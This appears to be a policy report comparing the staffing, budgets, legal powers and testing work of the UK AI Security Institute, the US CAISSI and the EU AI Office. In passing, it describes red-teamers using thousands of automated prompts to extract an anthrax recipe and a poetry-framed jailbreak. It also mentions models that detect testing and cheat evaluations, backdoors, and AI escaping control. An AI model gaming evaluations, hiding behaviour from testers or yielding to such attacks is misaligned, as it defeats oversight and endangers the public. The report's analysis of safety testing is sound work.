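# Staffing, budgets and technical expertise of government AI safety bodies compared with their mandates

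## The government bodies that test and regulate frontier AI

Several governments have set up bodies to test the most capable AI models or to regulate the companies that build them. The main ones, all established in 2023 or 2024, are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the United States, and the European Union's AI Office. UK AISI does research and has no regulatory powers, CAISSI is a small centre inside a standards agency, and the AI Office enforces a law. Other countries, including Japan and Canada, run smaller institutes.

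### Frontier models and how evaluators test them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. "General" means that the same model can write software, answer chemistry questions and hold a conversation. Models drop out of the category as better ones appear. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a frontier model when the British and American institutes tested it together in 2024, but it no longer is. EU law uses a broader term, "general-purpose AI model", for any model usable for many tasks. It places extra duties on providers of the most capable ones, those with "systemic risk".

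An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Most of the stages of an evaluation can be seen in DualChem, a chemistry benchmark (a standardised test for AI models) that the company Scale AI built with CAISSI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the first step was to choose a risk, so Scale asked which area of national security to start with and the government picked chemistry.

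The next step was to measure the risk that a novice could use a chatbot to make something dangerous. Earlier benchmarks had mostly used openly harmful requests, which a careful wrongdoer would avoid. Scale's experts instead compiled 600 realistic questions whose answers could serve good or bad ends, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them. Scale kept the questions from developers because a model trained on them can score well without having the skill being tested.

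Scale then ran about 30 frontier models through the questions. The models answered roughly half correctly, and the best reached about 67%. The researchers also compared the models' assessments of how dangerous each question was with the experts' ratings, and found that they often differed. Models that identified a question as potentially dangerous usually answered it anyway. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected refusals to become more common as risk rose and benefit fell, but found no such pattern.

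Someone must then interpret the scores. A minister cannot tell from a score of 67% whether a novice could use the model to make a weapon they could not make without it. An uplift study comes closer to answering that question by comparing how far one group gets with the model and another gets without it. CAISSI published draft guidance on such studies only in November 2026, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI", for "Super Intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) It is taking comments until 22 February 2027, so the method is still open to revision.

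In red-teaming, evaluators deliberately attack a model or its safeguards to find weaknesses. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives a first-hand account of four UK AISI staff trying to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. The chatbot refused at first. The team then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. After a successful attack, the institute tells the developer, which tries to repair the safeguard and reports back.

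Evaluators can do all this before or after a model is released. Testing before release, called pre-deployment testing, gives the developer a chance to fix the model or hold it back, but it depends on the developer handing the model over. Testing after release is easier to arrange. NIST records, for instance, that the US centre assessed GLM-5.2 after the Chinese company Z.ai released it as an open-weight model in June 2026. As with any open-weight model, anyone could already download its learned parameters, so no government could have recalled it.

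Test results can also be misleading. UK AISI researchers are studying whether models recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour, and the US centre has published research on models that cheat in evaluations. A low score on a dangerous skill may therefore reflect a safe model or a bad test, and telling which requires staff who understand both the model and the test.

### Why governments wanted expertise of their own

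Until 2023 governments learned about the dangers of frontier models mostly from the companies that made them. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street that year. He told The New York Times that the pace of development "was surprising even to them". Sunak argued for a public institute on the grounds that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". A developer that finds a dangerous capability in its own model bears the cost of delaying the release, while much of the harm from releasing it would fall on other people.

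A second reason was that developers understand their models, but the state holds much of the expertise on biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, some of it classified. Max Fenkell, who runs government relations at Scale, told FedScoop that in the chemistry partnership, the company knew how to build tests and the government knew the risks. He also argued that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones.

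*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, notes that AI testing has no equivalent of the US road safety regulator, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. American AI developers share their models under voluntary arrangements.

How far the new bodies have ended the reliance on developers is disputed. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), from the think tank the Federation of American Scientists, overstates that reliance when it argues that safety claims about AI still rest "entirely" on evaluations by the companies or vendors they choose. In April 2026 Anthropic gave UK AISI access to Mythos, a model it was withholding from the public because of its hacking ability, and the institute released its own findings six days after the announcement. But Anthropic chose to grant that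 access, and UK AISI researchers still do not learn how the leading companies train their models.

The stronger case for government testers is that they have things academics seldom have, such as early access to unreleased models, secret information about weapons, and direct contact with the people who can act on a warning. Breaking a safeguard is weak evidence that a state body is necessary, because outsiders can do it too. UK AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, but academics in Italy also got bomb-related instructions out of a model by phrasing the request as poetry.

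### The UK AI Security Institute

The British body is the oldest of the three. The government set up a taskforce on frontier AI in 2023 under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who now chairs its successor. Sunak announced that successor, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 at an international summit at Bletchley Park. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, and ministers said the change reflected a focus on national security and crime. The institute's work is still broader than its new name, since it lists alignment (whether AI systems behave as intended) and the resilience of society among its research areas, alongside cyber attacks.

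UK AISI is a research directorate within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute says its founders designed it "like a startup in the government", with technical staff from AI companies and universities working beside civil servants. No Act of Parliament created it, and it has no regulatory power, so it cannot order companies to do anything. It can test models, publish its findings or share them privately, and advise ministers.

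### The US centre and its three names

The United States announced an AI Safety Institute at the same Bletchley summit, according to the reference page *US AI Safety Institute*. The Biden administration placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The institute had an initial budget of $10 million and no direct regulatory authority. In August 2024 it signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and it later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with the British institute.

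The Trump administration kept the institute but changed its name. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported one candidate at the end of May 2025, but in June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a name without "Safety", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) confirmed that the centre would stay within the agency and would be industry's main point of contact in the government for testing.

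The third name came from a wider change of vocabulary. On 29 September 2026, the date on the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch. NIST's topic page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), was last modified the next day. By 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. CAISI therefore almost certainly became CAISSI between 29 September and 12 October.

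According to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), the order defines "Super Intelligence" using the existing US legal definition of artificial intelligence, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. The new name therefore does not mean that the centre now deals with machines cleverer than people. NIST's current page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes the centre's role as industry's point of contact almost exactly as NIST did in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

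CAISSI is still formally a centre inside a standards agency, and its agreements with American developers are voluntary. Its place in government has become less clear because the administration asked the centre's officials in autumn 2026 to report informally to a White House office.

### The EU AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the AI Office in 2024, the year the EU adopted its AI Act. The Office is a department of the Commission and, unlike an EU agency, has no separate legal identity. It is the only one of the three main bodies with a law to enforce. The Act allows the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, request information from their providers, require corrective measures and impose sanctions, and the Office does this work on the Commission's behalf.

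Regulation is only part of the Office's work. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists more than 125 staff in six units, only one of which is titled "AI Safety". Another handles regulation and compliance, and the others include units for robotics, health and innovation policy. The Office's job also includes helping European companies adopt AI. Its total headcount is therefore not directly comparable with that of UK AISI, a research institute with a single purpose.

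### Matching capacity to tasks

When CAISI got its name in 2025, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the continuity. In a statement that MacKenzie published in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Carson said the challenge for lawmakers was to give the centre "sufficient resources and authority to achieve its mission". Each of these bodies can be judged the same way, by whether its staff, money, computing power, access to models and legal power match the tasks it has been given.

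A government body may be equipped for some parts of overseeing an AI developer but not others, because oversight requires four abilities. The body has to see what the developer is doing, which requires access or a legal right to information. It has to test the models, which also requires engineers and computing power. It needs specialists to judge the results, including some in weapons rather than AI. To compel a change, it needs legal authority, or at least a government willing to use other kinds of pressure.

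CAISI, the American centre, receives $10 million a year, which the Associated Press put at about one-eighth of the British figure. That is roughly right, since UK AISI reports £66 million a year (about $88 million). But such comparisons are easy to get wrong. The New York Times compared CAISI's $10 million for the year with £360 million (about $480 million) of British government money, a ratio of 48 to 1. The British sum is more than five times UK AISI's yearly funding, so it must cover several years.

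A body's budget doesn't show all the resources it has for testing AI. UK AISI also has priority access to public computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion, and CAISI can share work with the Defense and Energy Departments, the intelligence agencies and companies such as Scale. The budget may also pay for work other than testing. For example, UK AISI funds outside researchers through a grant programme of more than £15 million.

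Comparing two bodies' resources also doesn't show whether either has enough for its work. UK AISI could have eight times the American budget and still be too small to keep up with the companies it studies, while a body with less money and a narrower task might have enough.

A larger budget can make up for some shortages, since a body with too few engineers can hire contractors and one without its own computers can rent them. But it would not give UK AISI the right to demand a model before release if Anthropic or OpenAI declined to hand it over. The AI Office, by contrast, can demand information and evaluate a model, but it needs people who can tell whether what a company sends back is complete.

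## Listing what each body is asked to do

Mission statements are too general to compare with a staff list or a budget. UK AISI's mission, for example, is to advance understanding of the most serious risks from AI, which a team of almost any size could work on. To judge whether a body has enough people, one first has to break its mission into tasks specific enough that a manager could say who would do each one, what they would produce and how often.

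In 2026, the American think tank IFP listed the tasks that officials had given the US centre, then called CAISI, in two documents. It grouped them into four workstreams: bringing AI experts into government; developing evaluations and standards; monitoring the field and running the evaluations; and passing the findings on to agencies, companies and international standards bodies. IFP then estimated the staff each workstream would need and used those estimates to calculate a total cost of up to $84 million a year.

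IFP separated building tests from running them because the two need people at different times. Engineers do most of the building at the start, and IFP expects a finished test to last many years before it needs a major update. That is probably optimistic, since evaluators learn little from a test once the best models pass it. Running the tests never stops, because developers keep releasing models. The work is also slow, because evaluators have to try different "scaffolding", the tools and instructions around a model, to find out the most it can do. They then have to read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to check whether it really solved a problem, or whether it failed only because the question was flawed. A body asked to "run evaluations" therefore needs both engineers and people who can interpret the results.

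### Sorting tasks by ability

IFP's workstreams are useful for budgeting, but none involves making a developer do anything. Sorting the tasks by the four abilities that oversight requires helps show whether a government can oversee developers: seeing, testing, judging and compelling. Some tasks require several of these abilities. Others, such as helping businesses adopt AI, require none but still need staff.

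A useful list also records who leads each task and how binding the task is. In a law, "shall" gives an agency a duty and "may" gives it permission. A recommendation in a policy plan creates no legal obligation.

### UK AISI: a mandate to inform

UK AISI has no founding statute, so its mandate is what ministers and the institute have published. The fullest version is the research agenda of May 2025, which the British technology trade association techUK summarised in *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). By then the government had refined the institute's mission to building a scientific evidence base that would help policymakers keep the country safe.

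The agenda has three parts. The first lists risks to study: cyberattacks, other crime, scientific work that could also cause harm, AI systems that escape human control, and the manipulation of public opinion. The second is better methods of evaluation. The third is technical solutions, including research on "control", or measures that keep an AI system within safe limits even if its aims are wrong.

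Most of this work is testing and judging. For example, the institute's Autonomous Systems team has published a benchmark that measures whether AI systems could copy themselves without human help. That task needs engineers to build the test and researchers who can explain to a minister how worrying a result is. What the institute can examine depends on its partnerships with AI companies. Its research on solutions does not involve overseeing anyone, though developers could use the results to make their models safer.

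The agenda does not oblige anyone to act on the institute's findings. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* pointed out in autumn 2025 that Britain had no equivalent of the EU's AI Act for the institute to enforce.

A mandate to inform has no obvious point of completion. In techUK's account, the agenda sets no minimum number of models to test and no deadlines, and the institute concentrates on research that universities and companies cannot do or are not doing. The number of staff it needs therefore depends heavily on how many risks it chooses to cover and how often it tests for them. It can fairly be judged on whether it tests the leading models for those risks early enough for someone to use the results.

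### The US centre: Lutnick's list and the Action Plan

The American centre's tasks are harder to list because they come from several documents with different legal force. Lutnick announced the basic list of six tasks on 3 June 2025 in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).

CAISI was asked to make voluntary agreements with developers, which is a way of seeing, and to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. It was also asked to test rival countries' systems for backdoors (hidden means of access) and other covert behaviour. It was to assess how American and rival systems compare and how widely other countries' systems are used, which is mostly judging. To support this work, it was to write guidelines and voluntary standards with the rest of NIST and develop test methods with other departments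 and the intelligence agencies. It was also to represent the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which is diplomacy and falls outside the four abilities.

None of the six involves compelling a developer. NIST now publishes the same six tasks under the name CAISSI.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan followed on 23 July 2025. The full text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) includes seventeen recommended actions that name CAISI, which matches the "seventeen taskings" in NIST's *Careers at CAISI*. One action, to build and maintain security-related evaluations with other agencies and research institutions, appears in identical words under both national security and biosecurity, so the plan gives the centre sixteen different tasks.

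CAISI is the only named lead for three of the sixteen actions: evaluating frontier models for national security risks, examining rivals' AI systems for vulnerabilities and foreign influence, and studying whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. Most of the others are joint or supporting work, and some are small. For example, CAISI is to host at least two meetings a year on evaluation methods and advise on an assurance standard for the intelligence agencies. Another action would only add CAISI to the offices that government security chiefs consult about AI incidents.

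All of these are recommendations. IFP calls the plan a "should" and not a "shall", and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also stresses that the plan's main proposals are only proposals. This may make little practical difference to the centre's staff, since NIST treats the list as current work. But no law requires the centre to complete the list, which matters more to anyone who wants to hold the centre to it.

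### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Unlike the Action Plan, the order uses the word "shall", but it gives the main duties to other agencies.

Section 3 of the order requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. They must also set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides the threshold and must consult several other officials.

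The same three agencies have to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether its model is over the threshold. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government can also choose those partners together. The agencies had 60 days to do all this. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calculates the deadline as 1 August 2026.

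"Shall" here binds government agencies, but companies can decline to take part. Section 3 also states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for new AI models. The Congressional Research Service, which advises American lawmakers, warns that the scheme would have gaps if major developers stayed out. It adds that the order relies on existing funds and does not make clear which organisations should do technical work such as benchmarking.

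The order does not mention CAISI. It requires the three agencies to consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director and allows them to coordinate with other agencies "as appropriate". This wording allows CAISI to be involved, and Reuters reported in October 2026 that the centre plays a role in the framework for testing models before deployment. But CAISI has that role by arrangement, so the administration could end it without amending the order.

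The order also created an overlap on cyber capabilities. Lutnick had limited the centre to leading unclassified evaluations, so a classified benchmark was never clearly its job. But the Action Plan put CAISI in the lead on national security risks, including cyber risks, without that limit. NIST also still lists a team at the centre that evaluates offensive cyber capabilities. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials in June asking that the centre be able to continue its mission alongside the NSA.

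Under the order, the NSA does much of the judging as well as the testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because the same director sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The director must consult other officials, which is a partial check, but they all work for the same administration.

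### Which American tasks rest on statute

NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions* separates congressional instructions from presidential ones. The distinction matters because a president can rescind an executive order but not a statute. In October 2023, President Biden ordered NIST to write guidelines on generative AI and make testing environments available, and Trump rescinded that order on his first day back in office.

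The main statute on NIST's AI work, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, requires NIST to advance standards and guidelines for AI, develop a voluntary framework for managing risk, take part in standard-setting organisations and support standards for detecting bias. The duty on bias remains even though the Action Plan recommends removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's risk framework.

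Testing has a weaker legal basis. NIST's director "may" support research on benchmarks, auditing and safety, and "may" set up testbeds to study how AI systems fail. These permissions cover much of the centre's work, but the section contains no duty to test frontier models before release and no power to demand access to them. The statute does not mention the centre. If a future commerce secretary closed the centre, NIST would still have to work on AI standards but could stop evaluating frontier models without breaching this section.

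FedScoop reports that Congress has not formally authorised the centre and that a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would do so. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) tracks a separate bill that would establish an AI centre in law. The House science committee advanced that bill on 25 June 2026.

The US government can sometimes compel a developer without using CAISI. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the Commerce Department formally decided to impose export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and CAISI was only peripherally involved.

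### The AI Office: enforcement and everything else

The AI Office is the only one of the three bodies with tasks in all four categories. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the powers over general-purpose models that took effect on 2 August 2026. These powers correspond closely to the four abilities.

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Office can require a provider to hand over technical documents, summaries of training data and other information. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model if those documents are insufficient, or if the Act's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts for this and request access to the model, including its source code. Article 93 lets it require a provider to comply with the Act, reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, withdraw the model from the market. Article 101 adds fines of up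 to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Every step in this list requires judgement, though no article covers it separately. Someone at the Office has to recognise that a set of documents is insufficient before an evaluation can start on that ground, and someone has to decide whether a risk is serious enough to justify a recall.

The Office has some choice about when to use these powers. Christoph contrasts routinely sending information requests to every company with waiting until something goes wrong. Routine requests would need far more staff, so the enforcement workload depends partly on the Office's own policy.

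Enforcement is only part of the Office's work. Transformer counted "well over 100 responsibilities" for the Office but gave no breakdown, so it is unclear from the count how much of the work concerns frontier models. One of its examples was fines of up to 7% of turnover, more than twice the maximum for providers of general-purpose models.

The Office also has coordination responsibilities. It worked with companies and others on the Code of Practice, a set of commitments that providers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, and it helped prepare guidelines on the rules. This work overlaps with enforcement, because the Commission has said that companies that do not sign the Code can expect more requests for information. The Office also promotes AI adoption, which has much less to do with supervising developers.

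Enforcement may become a larger share of the Office's work. In May 2026 EU institutions were negotiating the Digital Omnibus, a change to the law that would make the Office the sole supervisor of AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, and of AI systems within very large online platforms.

### The three mandates compared

| | UK AISI | CAISSI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| See | Voluntary access through partnerships with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers; shared intelligence on foreign projects | Legal power to demand documents and information |
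| Test | Evaluations and red-teaming, a core task | Unclassified evaluations for national security risks; the Treasury, NSA and CISA have the classified cyber benchmark | Legal power to evaluate models, with outside experts if needed |
| Judge | Interprets results for ministers, regulators and developers | Assesses capabilities and risks for US agencies; the NSA's director decides the "covered frontier model" threshold | Decides whether providers comply and whether a systemic risk is serious |
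| Compel | No power | No power; other parts of government have used export controls | Can require fixes, withdrawal or recall, and the Commission can impose fines |
| Basis | Ministerial decisions and its own research agenda | Commerce Secretary's statement, Action Plan recommendations and NIST's general AI statute | EU AI Act |
| Tasks outside oversight | Research on making AI safer | Opposing foreign regulation; supporting US standards abroad | Promoting AI adoption and innovation |

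### Common mistakes in using the list

Research bodies have different tasks from regulators, but people often judge them by the same standard. UK AISI has no power to stop a release, so it has not failed if a developer releases a model after the institute finds a weakness in it. It would have failed if it had missed the weakness or told the developer too late. The same distinction applies to Transformer's complaint that the US centre has been "sidelined". The centre was never supposed to block models, so its absence from the final decision on Mythos and Fable is unsurprising. It is more troubling if officials decided without the centre's technical advice, because advising other agencies is one of its jobs.

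Another mistake is to compare a whole office's staff with a task that only one unit performs. The AI Office has more than 125 staff, but Christoph describes the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small. An average of roughly one person for each of 100 responsibilities is also meaningless, because one responsibility might be a yearly meeting and another the evaluation of a frontier model.

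Tasks given to NIST as a whole can also be mistaken for the centre's own. NIST (2026) told its advisory committee that the Action Plan names the agency in more than 25 actions, but only sixteen distinct actions mention the centre. For cyber testing, a count of CAISI's staff can understate the number of people involved, because it leaves out everyone at the NSA, CISA and the Treasury who works on the classified benchmark.

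## Counting staff with the right technical skills

Published staff figures for the three bodies conflict, mostly because they count different people. In December 2024, Voss (2024), a member of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act, argued in *Getting serious about AI rules* that Britain had five times the EU's capacity for overseeing AI. He compared more than 150 people at the British institute with around 30 at the AI Office, but those 30 were only the people implementing the Act. The whole Office had about 85 staff, which would make the ratio less than two to one. The other 55 had jobs such as international coordination, which was a reason to leave them out, but the British figure probably included policy and support staff too.

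### How to read a headcount

Some figures cover more than one organisation. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces a British minister's answer from February 2024, which gave a combined figure of roughly 200 officials for the institute and the government's AI Policy Directorate. Anyone who took this figure for the institute alone would wrongly conclude that the institute has since shrunk.

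Other figures include only technical staff. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had roughly 100 employees. In July, its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, reported more than 100 technical staff in its annual report (DSIT, 2026). AISI also has policy, operations and strategy teams, whose size its website does not give, so the newspaper probably reported the technical count as the total.

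Staffing ratios give a rough estimate of the total. IFP puts the ratio of technical to support staff at between 6:1 and 10:1, which it describes as in line with UK AISI. That would add 10 to 17 support staff to the 100 technical staff, plus policy staff. The total is therefore probably above 110, and the 150 that Voss reported in 2024 is plausible.

Budget documents count posts, including some that are empty. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* shows 93 positions for AI in 2026 but only 82 "full-time equivalents", a unit equal to one person working full time for a year. It also requests 34 new positions at the US centre but projects only 25 full-time equivalents from them in the first year, because hiring takes time. Promised posts are even less certain. According to Voss, the European Commission promised 80 extra staff for the AI Act in December 2023, but a year later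 he could count only about 30 people working on it.

A headcount also doesn't show how long people will stay. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025), a list of people hired outside the normal rules, includes UK AISI's head of testing, on a 24-month appointment. According to DSIT's *Response* to a question about such hires, the institute has made short-term appointments to get skills the civil service lacks. These people can do the work as well as permanent staff, but the institute has to replace them more often. The Commission's list can't be used to count them, since it omits anyone whose name the government has kept confidential.

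A headcount can also include people who work for another organisation. In October 2026 Reuters, citing The Information, reported a plan to move three senior officials from the US centre to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. If they stayed on the centre's payroll, its headcount would not change, even if it lost much of their time.

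### The US centre: about 30 people

NIST's budget figures do not list the centre's staff separately. The 93 positions cover all of the agency's AI work, which NIST (2026) divides between the centre and its much older Information Technology Laboratory. The centre therefore has at most 93 positions, and probably well under that.

Transformer reported in July 2026 that UK AISI had more than three times the centre's staff. The centre therefore had at most 33 people if that comparison used a British figure of about 100, or fewer than 50 if it used 150.

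The centre's budget gives another estimate. IFP assumes that each employee costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and other costs, and adds about 30% for overheads, contractors and computing. On those assumptions, the centre's $10 million appropriation would support 22 people. The $15 million it had in 2026, including a temporary loan from another government fund, would support 33.

A reasonable estimate for mid-2026 is therefore about 30 staff. The number may have fallen since, because the Associated Press reported departures in November in its story on ABC News. The three officials in the White House plan would be a tenth of a staff of 30.

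Almost all of these people probably have technical skills. In February 2025, when NIST was expecting layoffs, Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025) cited sources who said that every employee of what was then the AI Safety Institute had technical expertise. Having technical expertise is a broader category than doing technical work, since it would include an engineer who manages company agreements.

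### The AI Office: growing, but mostly outside the safety unit

The AI Office has grown quickly, to more than 140 staff by spring 2026, including more than 40 in its AI safety unit. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, gave these figures in a reply to the European Parliament, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Commission's website still lists more than 125.

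The total has therefore risen by about two-thirds since Voss's count of 85. The figures of 30 and 40 can't be compared to measure growth in staff working on frontier models, because the 30 were working on the whole AI Act and the 40 belong to one unit. Voss had wanted more than 200 people in two of the Office's units by the end of 2025, but the entire Office had not reached that number by spring 2026.

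MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reports that the Office intends to hire another 53 people. They would centralise enforcement of the AI Act and run a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies can try out new systems. Many of them may therefore never evaluate a frontier model.

### Which skills the bodies have

The published totals don't separate machine-learning researchers from biologists or lawyers. Team descriptions and job titles give some idea of the mix, though not exact numbers.

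Machine learning is the core skill at the British and American bodies. UK AISI's chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The US centre's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI. Of the 34 posts NIST has requested, 14 are for AI research scientists, research engineers or evaluation scientists. The AI Office is harder to assess, because Virkkunen's statement that most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity", doesn't show how many have trained or studied large models.

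Cybersecurity is well covered. UK AISI recruits from the intelligence agencies, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The US centre has a cyber team and has asked for two senior specialists in offensive hacking. The AI Office can also get help from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic has offered ENISA access to Mythos.

Expertise in biology and chemistry looks weaker, at least outside Britain. According to The New York Times, UK AISI's staff included weapons inspectors and public health researchers. The US centre has a chemical and biological team, but none of the 34 posts it requested has "biologist" or "chemist" in its title, even though NIST cites chemical and biological threats to justify the funding. Two are for "physical scientists", who could be chemists. The centre relied on experts at Scale for its chemistry benchmark. IFP expects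 the Energy and Homeland Security departments to help with such tests, so the gap matters less if those departments have staff to spare. Virkkunen's reply did not single out any biological or chemical expertise at the AI Office, which may have to rely on the outside experts that the AI Act lets it appoint.

The AI Office needs lawyers far more than the other two, because companies can challenge its decisions. It advertised for technical specialists in March 2024 but, according to Voss, did not advertise for legal and policy staff until that December. The US request includes no legal posts, which makes sense because the centre has no rules to enforce.

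Some risks call for other skills. A UK AISI job advertisement on Jobs Radar describes a team that studies how AI affects its users, including whether it can manipulate them. The team combines machine learning with cognitive and behavioural science, and it runs randomised trials with human participants, which a body staffed only by engineers would struggle to design.

The American gaps were unlikely to close soon, because none of the six teams NIST lists at the centre was hiring on 30 September 2026. With about 30 people, the centre would average five per team, so one resignation could remove a fifth of its capacity in a field.

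### A worked example: staff-weeks per model

A staff-week is one person's work for one week. Dividing the staff-weeks available for testing by the number of new models gives a rough idea of how closely a body could examine each one. The estimate below depends on these assumptions:

- **Releases:** Developers release 24 major models a year. This is an assumption, not a count, and corresponds to six developers releasing one each every three months. Some are faster: according to NIST, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, about two months after GLM-5.2.
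- **Coverage:** Each body tests every one of those models.
- **Working year:** Each person works 44 weeks a year after holidays, sickness and training.
- **Time on testing:** Technical staff spend a third of their time testing particular models. The rest goes on research, building tools, writing guidance and advising officials.
- **Technical staff:** UK AISI has 100. The US centre has 25 out of about 30. The AI Office has 25 in its safety unit, since Virkkunen said only that a majority of the 40 were technical.

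| | Technical staff | Staff-weeks for testing each year | Staff-weeks per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | 100 | 1,467 | 61 |
| US centre | 25 | 367 | 15 |
| AI Office safety unit | 25 | 367 | 15 |

The results are sensitive to the assumptions. With only 12 major releases, each body would have twice as much time per model, and if technical staff did nothing but test, each would have three times as much. If the British and American bodies divide their time alike, the four-to-one ratio between them would stay the same, because it would depend only on their staff numbers.

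UK AISI appears to examine fewer models in more depth. DSIT reports that the institute has tested more than 30 models, or about 13 a year if that covers the period from its launch in November 2023 to March 2026. At that rate, its current staff would have well over 100 staff-weeks per model.

Fifteen staff-weeks of work has to fit into the time before release. Executive Order 14409 allows for 30 days of early access, so the centre would need about four people working on nothing else. They would have to cover hacking, biology, chemistry and the model's general abilities, and read the transcripts. UK AISI could assign about 14 people over the same period. If two developers released models in the same month, each team would be half as big.

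NIST's targets suggest that a full evaluation takes much longer than 15 staff-weeks. NIST plans to publish four evaluation reports on frontier models in 2027 with its existing resources, or eight if Congress funds the 34 extra posts. The new staff would provide about 1,100 staff-weeks in their first year, or 275 for each additional report. Even if they spent only a third of their time on these reports, each one would take about 92 staff-weeks, six times the estimate in the table. The centre may examine more models than this, because it can test them without publishing a report, but the targets suggest that it cannot examine 24 a year in the depth that a published report requires.

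### Comparing them with developers' own teams

Comparing government bodies with companies' safety teams takes more care than comparing governments with each other. The New York Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have teams working on safety controls, but it doesn't give their sizes. A company's "safety" staff might include people who moderate content, protect its computers from hackers or train the model to refuse requests, as well as people who test for dangerous abilities, but only the testers do the same work as government evaluators.

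A government wouldn't need to match a company's staff count, even if that count were reliable, because checking a safeguard takes fewer people than designing, building and maintaining one. It is more useful to compare the time the company spent testing a model for a given danger with the time the government had to check the result.

### Is a small expert team enough?

One argument for small teams is that a few very good people can find serious problems quickly. UK AISI's six-hour attack on OpenAI's chatbot would have taken less than two staff-weeks even if ten people had worked on it. Transformer reports that the US centre, though small, is widely thought to have some of the best technical talent in Washington.

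Small teams can also use other people's work. Several national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, already use Inspect, UK AISI's free software for running evaluations. IFP argues that the US centre needs few people to test general capabilities because industry already does this well. The centre could concentrate on dangers companies are less able to assess, such as those involving classified information.

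A similar argument applies to larger bodies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call UK AISI's technical staff its most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. They want the institute to focus on work only it can do and to avoid, for example, funding research. But it already runs a grant programme, and they also propose new work, including helping British testing companies grow. Their advice would prevent overstretching only if the institute dropped some existing tasks.

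The main argument against small teams is that they can't test for enough kinds of danger. A few people can find a way past a safeguard in a day, which is enough to show that the safeguard is weak. Concluding that a model is reasonably safe takes far longer, because evaluators have to look for many kinds of danger and find none. IFP adds that nobody yet knows how to test reliably for hidden backdoors, and that a government could put many more people on the problem before adding more stopped being worthwhile.

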